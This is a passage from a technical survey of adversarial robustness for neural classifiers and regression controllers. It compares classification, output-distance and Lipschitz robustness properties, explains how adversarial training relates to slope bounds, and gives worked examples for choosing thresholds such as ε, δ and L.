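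Among the adversarially trained networks, the ratio on Restricted ImageNet is 33 times the ratio on MNIST. Multiplying each ratio by ε gives a limit on the output change over the whole ball, and these limits differ much less: 0.88 for MNIST, 0.51 for SVHN, 0.81 for CIFAR-10 and 1.44 for Restricted ImageNet. This is roughly what one would expect if adversarial training limits how far the output moves within the ball, whatever the ball's size, instead of aiming for a particular L. But four datasets with different networks can't establish this.

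The measurements also help explain why adversarial training protected against SR and SCR attacks but not LR attacks in the 2022 experiments. An LR attack succeeds if the ratio exceeds L anywhere in the ball, so a network can become 16 times less steep, as happened on CIFAR-10, and still fail a test with L = 10.

A low slope and a stable class don't always go together. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues also trained a network with a penalty on its input gradient. Its ratio was 28.53, close to the 26.23 for adversarial training, but its accuracy under attack was 21.32%, less than half that of adversarial training. On Restricted ImageNet, adversarial training and two settings of TRADES reached accuracies under attack within 0.15 percentage points of one another, but their ratios were 288, 397 and 201. Both cases are consistent with the margin rule, because the networks' margins can differ.

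*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) reports a similar case. Its variant of adversarial training gave clearly smaller ratios than other methods on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 its ratio was relatively large, but it had the highest accuracy of all the methods at the inputs where the search found the steepest change. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark and collection of robust models, supports the broader pattern. Among CIFAR-10 models with the same architecture, the ordinary one was the steepest at every layer. The robust models differed considerably, however, and two were nearly as steep as the ordinary one in the middle layers, possibly because they used a different activation function.

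CR and LR are compatible on these datasets. Yang and colleagues found that the closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in their most different pixel, nearly seven times the usual attack radius. They prove that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some function classifies every data point correctly, keeps the same class within radius r of each point, and has a slope of at most 1/r in each output. This function scores each class by its distance from the input. For CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106 and the slope bound L would be about 9.4. The proof doesn't show how to train a network that has both properties on new images.

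### When adversarial training does penalise the slope

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, prove a direct link between adversarial training and the Jacobian J, the matrix of the outputs' slopes. Their theorem applies to a version that searches for the largest distance between the logits at x and at the anchor. It assumes a ReLU network and a ball so small that no unit switches on or off inside it. The network is then exactly linear in the ball, and for a disturbance v

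f(x̂ + v) − f(x̂) = Jv

The largest output change is therefore ε times the operator norm of J, which is the largest factor by which J can stretch a disturbance. If both distances measure the largest change in any coordinate, this norm is the largest sum of absolute slopes for any one logit. Penalising the output change is then equivalent to penalising the norm, and SR with δ = εL is equivalent to LR with L. The theorem also requires the limit of very large search steps, where each step depends only on the latest gradient.

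Standard adversarial training uses cross-entropy instead, which penalises the slope less evenly. In a small ball, the loss rises by about ε times the sum of its absolute slopes over all pixels. With two classes, this comes to

ε · (1 − p_c) · S

where S is again the sum of the margin's absolute slopes. At p_c = 0.5 the factor in the middle is 0.5, and at p_c = 0.9999 it is 0.0001. A network can therefore be very steep around images it classifies with great confidence and pay almost nothing for it, as long as the margin stays large.

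Roth and colleagues' experiments suggest that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to small input changes, even without a penalty that targets this sensitivity. They trained seven-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and computed the Jacobian of the last hidden layer at 200 test images and at attacked copies of them. Adversarial training considerably reduced the Jacobian's singular values, which measure how much the network stretches small input changes in different directions. Directly penalizing the largest singular value at each training image had a similar effect. When they tuned this penalty to match adversarial training's accuracy on unattacked images, the two methods protected equally well against attacks. A penalty on each layer's weight matrix, which doesn't depend on the data, barely changed the singular values.

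The adversarially trained networks were also close to linear throughout a ball of the size used in training, which makes a sudden drop like the one from 0.90 to 0.60 within 0.001 unlikely around most images. In a nearly linear network, a limit on the change at the edge of the ball also limits the change nearer the center, in proportion to the distance from it, so LR holds for a moderate L. The loss doesn't guarantee this, though. Adversarial training enlarged the linear regions around test images but not around random inputs. A Lipschitz constant for the whole input space requires more than this local effect, but LR around data points doesn't.

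Recent measurements add little to what is known about standard adversarial training. In Xu and Sivaranjani's 2025 comparison, a Jacobian penalty made the robust network flat, and they computed their slope limits at only 20 points. In 2026, Mandal and colleagues measured the steepest change between any two training images in 100 MNIST networks with ordinary training. This steepest change grew by a factor of about 1.4 for every tenfold increase in the number of training images and hardly depended on network size. It is not known whether adversarial training alters this growth.

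### A search that falls short and an average that hides failures

The guarantees above depend on the highest loss in the ball, but projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for a high loss and may miss the highest. Training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, as Brau and colleagues point out. For example, PGD might stop at an input with a loss of 0.3, where the true class has a probability of 0.74, while another input in the ball has a loss of 1.2 and a true-class probability of 0.30. The loss PGD found is well below 0.693, but the other input violates SCR with η = 0.52, and also violates CR if the network has two classes.

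Even a perfect search for worst-case inputs would leave a second gap, because training lowers the average loss over all data points. Suppose 96 of 100 images have a worst-case loss of 0.02 and the other four have a worst-case loss of 2. The average is about 0.1, which would correspond to a probability of 0.90 for the true class, but at the worst inputs around those four images the probability is only 0.14.

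An average worst-case loss of t limits the number of failures, because at most a fraction t/0.693 of the data points can have a worst-case loss of 0.693 or more. For t = 0.1, that limit is 14%. To rule out any failure among the 60,000 MNIST training images, the average would have to be below 0.000012. The largest worst-case loss in the dataset is more useful than the average if the aim is a property that holds around every point.

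These limits apply only to the data points used in training. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network withstood the attack on 93.45% of the training images and 43.51% of the test images, a gap of 49.94 percentage points. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap only to 44.05 points and raised the average slope ratio from 26.23 to 31.59. On SVHN, dropout narrowed the gap from 25.74 to 6.48 points and lowered the ratio from 16.51 to 11.68.

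In the table below, t is the true highest cross-entropy in the ball around one data point, and output distance is the largest change in any output.

| Property | Result of a low t | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| SCR on probabilities | Covered | η = e^(−t) |
| CR | Covered under a condition | t is below 0.693 |
| SR on probabilities | Covered under a condition | δ is at least 1 − e^(−t) |
| SCR on logits | Missed | A common shift can take the true class's logit below any threshold |
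| SR on logits | Missed | Logits can move by any amount while the margin stays large |
| LR on probabilities | Missed | It can fail at distances below (1 − e^(−t))/L |
| LR on logits | Missed | Neither the size nor the steepness of a change in the logits has a limit |

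## Which property and which thresholds suit a given task?

Classification robustness (CR) and strong classification robustness (SCR) suit data in which no true class boundary crosses an ε-ball. Suppose inputs are single numbers, ε is 0.1, and two training points at 0.40 and 0.55 have different labels. Their balls run from 0.30 to 0.50 and from 0.45 to 0.65, so CR requires the network to assign an input of 0.47 to both classes, which is impossible. SCR on probabilities is also impossible to satisfy here if η is above 0.5, but a network can satisfy SCR on logits by raising both classes' scores above η.

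Output-distance robustness (SR) and Lipschitz robustness (LR) can't become unsatisfiable in this way, since a constant network satisfies both whatever the labels are. They do limit the margins of a network that answers correctly. Suppose both anchors have margin M. The input 0.47 lies in both balls, so under SR each logit can differ by at most 2δ between the anchors, and one class's lead over the other can change by at most 4δ. That lead has to go from at least M to at most −M, a change of at least 2M. M is therefore at most 2δ, and at such margins SR doesn't guarantee the class.

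For LR, *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) states that if two training points of different classes lie very close together, a classifier with no training errors needs a large Lipschitz constant near them. This is true if the outputs at the two points must differ by a fixed amount, but a network that only has to rank the classes correctly can keep the constant small by making its margins tiny.

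Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding CR and SCR because of such contradictions. They also consider the assumption behind CR usually valid, since most datasets give each image a single label. But people may disagree with that label or be unsure what the image shows. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compares CIFAR-10 labels with people's judgements of the images. A few labels contradict those judgements, and some other images are hard for people to recognise. Near such images, a drop from 51% to 49% may be the right response, but CR forbids it.

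### Are the classes far enough apart?

Yang and colleagues measured how close images of different classes come to each other, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel. Two balls of radius ε can't overlap if their centres are more than 2ε apart.

| Dataset | 2ε for the usual ε | Closest training images of different classes | That distance as a multiple of 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 3.7 |
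| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.180 | 18 |

In every dataset, the closest test and training images with different labels were somewhat farther apart than this. The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures exclude a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

If all classes are at least 2r apart, it is possible to construct an accurate classifier with a bounded slope. Its score for each class is the distance from the input to the nearest possible image of that class, divided by r, and it picks the class with the lowest score. An image scores 0 for its true class and at least 2 for every other. Moving the image by r changes each score by at most 1, so the true class's score is then at most 1 and the others are at least 1. This is the margin rule with a margin of 2 and L = 1/r. Yang and colleagues conclude that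 the loss of accuracy in robust networks comes from current training methods and isn't inherent in the task.

The phrase "nearest possible image" is the weak point, because a training set contains only a sample of each class, and a classifier may exist that no learning method can find. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs such a case. Each input has many coordinates that are randomly +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule maps them to one of two labels. One further coordinate also indicates the label, but its value is tiny. A network can reach 100% accuracy using that coordinate alone, but an attack can set it to zero, so a robust network has to learn the arbitrary rule.

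With 50,000 training points, Prach and Lampert's construction uses 22 random coordinates, which have about 4.2 million possible combinations. The training data cover at most 1.2% of them, and any method can only guess on the rest, so its average accuracy under attack stays below 51%. Yet the classes are perfectly separated, because inputs with different labels differ by 2 in at least one coordinate. Real images are less extreme, but they found that more training data reliably improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

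The separation between images in a dataset also doesn't establish whether every image inside the ball around one of them still fits its label. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that withstood attack on 73.71% of test images at ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. They showed three members of their team and GPT-4 the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the network. By their criterion, 727 of these images no longer fitted their labels. For 39% of the 727, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network. CR at this radius therefore seems to require an answer that people would call wrong or unclear for about 7% of the test set. This is a rough estimate, because there were only three human raters and all were on the research team.

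The problem is worse when the ball allows a few pixels to change by any amount. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), people labelled 100 digits altered in this way. For 48 of them, at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new digit. Classifiers that were more robust to ordinary attacks matched these new labels less often, because they kept the old class, as CR requires.

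Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, object that the classes overlap, since a photograph that looks like a cat may show a dog from behind. They estimate that this overlap limits certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 67.49%, compared with 62.84% for the best method in 2023. Their calculation spreads each class's distribution over a ball of radius ε, which increases the overlap. But if the classes were more than 2ε apart, this spreading would create no overlap, so the limit depends on how one estimates the distributions from a finite dataset. The network by Bartoldson and colleagues scored above this limit, but its accuracy was measured under attack rather than proven.

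*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) studies two-class problems and classifiers flexible enough to draw any boundary. It proves that making the best possible classifier robust moves it by a distance of at most order ε or √ε, depending on how regular the original classifier was. Halving ε therefore halves the limit in the first case and cuts it by about 29% in the second. Because the limit is on distance, a small shift can still affect many images if they lie close to the boundary.

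### Thresholds that a person can interpret

CR has one threshold, ε, which one can judge by looking at perturbed images. CR is also what most users of a classifier want. Someone sorting post, for example, cares whether a 7 is still read as a 7, but hardly cares whether the network's confidence rises from 51% to 91%. Rescaling the logits doesn't affect CR. If the ε-balls contain no true class boundary, CR is the natural property to verify, whichever loss one trains with.

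The other properties are suitable when a person or another system uses the scores. If a system passes every image with less than 90% confidence to a human, SCR on probabilities with η = 0.9 is a suitable property. If a doctor reads the probabilities, SR with δ = 0.05 ensures that they change by at most five percentage points. Neither threshold has a meaning of its own when applied to logits.

The Lipschitz constant L is the hardest threshold to interpret. Casadio and colleagues rate Lipschitz robustness as the most desirable property but also the least interpretable, because it requires a person to relate distances between images to distances between outputs. For example, it is hard to picture what it means for the probabilities to move by at most twice the distance between two images. The meaning of L also depends on the distance measure. If brightening a whole MNIST image by 0.1 moves a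 logit by 1, the ratio of output change to input change is 10 when the input change is measured by the largest pixel change and 0.36 when it is measured by Euclidean distance.

### Networks that predict a number

A regression or control network has no classes, so CR and SCR aren't defined for it, and the choice is between SR and LR. To train the glider controller, Kessler and colleagues had to replace cross-entropy in the attack with root-mean-square error and change other parts of the algorithm that relied on classes.

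Here δ is easier to choose because it has the units of the output. For the glider, it is the largest unwanted shift in the centre of mass that the flight can tolerate. L can be meaningful too, because control engineers often have a target for the ratio of output change to input change, which they call a gain.

The same ε can be large for one input and small for another. In the glider's data, pitch runs from −0.93 to −0.07 and horizontal position from 0.48 to 41.7, so an ε of 0.1 would cover 12% of the range in pitch but only 0.2% of the range in position. Kessler and colleagues therefore rescaled the inputs to between 0 and 1 for training. After rescaling, ε is a fraction of each input's range, and L has to be interpreted in the same rescaled units.

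SR and LR assume that the correct output changes slowly, though they assume nothing about class boundaries. A thermostat that should switch from 0 to 1 at 20 degrees breaks SR with δ = 0.5 around any anchor whose ball contains readings on both sides of 20. Such a controller requires either exempting the switching region or accepting wrong outputs there.

### Setting the thresholds for one classifier

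One example is a digit classifier that outputs logits, with input and output distances both measured by the largest change in any coordinate. The first choice is ε, which should match the size of the expected disturbances. On MNIST, ε also has to stay below 0.368, half the separation between classes, and people should still recognise the attacked images. This example uses ε = 0.1.

The next step is to measure the margins on undisturbed held-out images. Suppose ten correctly classified images have margins of 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 12. By the margin rule, SR guarantees the class if the margin is above 2δ. The median margin is 6, so δ should be below 3, and 2.5 leaves a little room. If large output changes close to the anchor also matter, setting L = δ/ε = 25 keeps the same limit at the edge of the ball and tightens it closer to the anchor. If only the class matters, LR adds unnecessary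 difficulty.

| δ | L = δ/ε | Margin must be above | Images with a guaranteed class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 8 | 2 of 10 |
| 2.5 | 25 | 5 | 6 of 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 8 of 10 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 | 10 of 10 |

The table assumes that the network satisfies SR and that training leaves the margins as they were.

SR with δ = 4 doesn't guarantee that the typical image keeps its class. If its two highest logits are 7 and 1, the true class's logit can fall to 3 while the rival's rises to 5, which changes the predicted class without violating SR. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* recommends SR for avoiding misclassification of disturbed images, but this works only if δ is small enough relative to the margins between logits. For example, one network verified by Casadio and colleagues satisfied SR with δ = 10 around every image but CR around only 34% of them.

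Training can also make a sensible choice of δ ineffective by shrinking the margins. Suppose the logits of the typical image move by up to 5 within the ball. Halving all the logits reduces this movement to 2.5 and satisfies SR, but it also reduces the margin from 6 to 3, well below the required 5. So the margins need measuring again after training. If they have shrunk, lowering δ further may shrink them more, and giving the prediction loss more weight is probably better.

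If δ were far too tight, say 0.1, a network that met it only by shrinking its logits would have to divide them by 50. The margin would drop to 0.12, and with two classes the true class's probability would fall from 0.998 to 0.53. A strong constraint can also keep the network from learning the differences between classes.

How tightly output changes can be restricted without reducing accuracy evidently depends on the network. Yang and colleagues trained two networks on MNIST with TRADES, which penalises output changes, and doubled the penalty's weight from 3 to 6. In the smaller network, the average ratio of output change to input change fell from 7.83 to 2.87, but accuracy fell from 98.96% to 97.54%, and accuracy under attack from 96.66% to 93.68%. In the larger network, the ratio fell from 2.14 to 1.36 and both accuracies rose slightly.

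A suitable value of L also depends on the data. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* reports that the penalty was inactive when L was about 0.7 or higher. With L = 0.032 and a linear classifier, accuracy rose by 0.12 points on MNIST but fell by 2.66 on CIFAR-10 and by 8.01 on Imagenette. The paper attributes the drop on Imagenette to slower training within a fixed number of rounds.

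Underconfidence on held-out images is an early sign that L or δ may be too tight. For example, a network might be right 95% of the time but report an average confidence of 70%. Chiron and colleagues explain that when the true probabilities change sharply between nearby inputs, a network with a low L can only produce a smoothed version of them, so it is less confident than it should be.

If a network's bound L covers all pairs of inputs, the separation between classes also sets a minimum for L. Two images of different classes at distance d can both have margin M only if L is at least M/d. With M = 6 and MNIST's smallest such distance, 0.737, L must be at least 8.1. Guaranteeing the class throughout the ball requires L to be below M/(2ε), which is 30 here. Some value of L satisfies both limits exactly when d is greater than 2ε, which is also the condition for the balls not to overlap.
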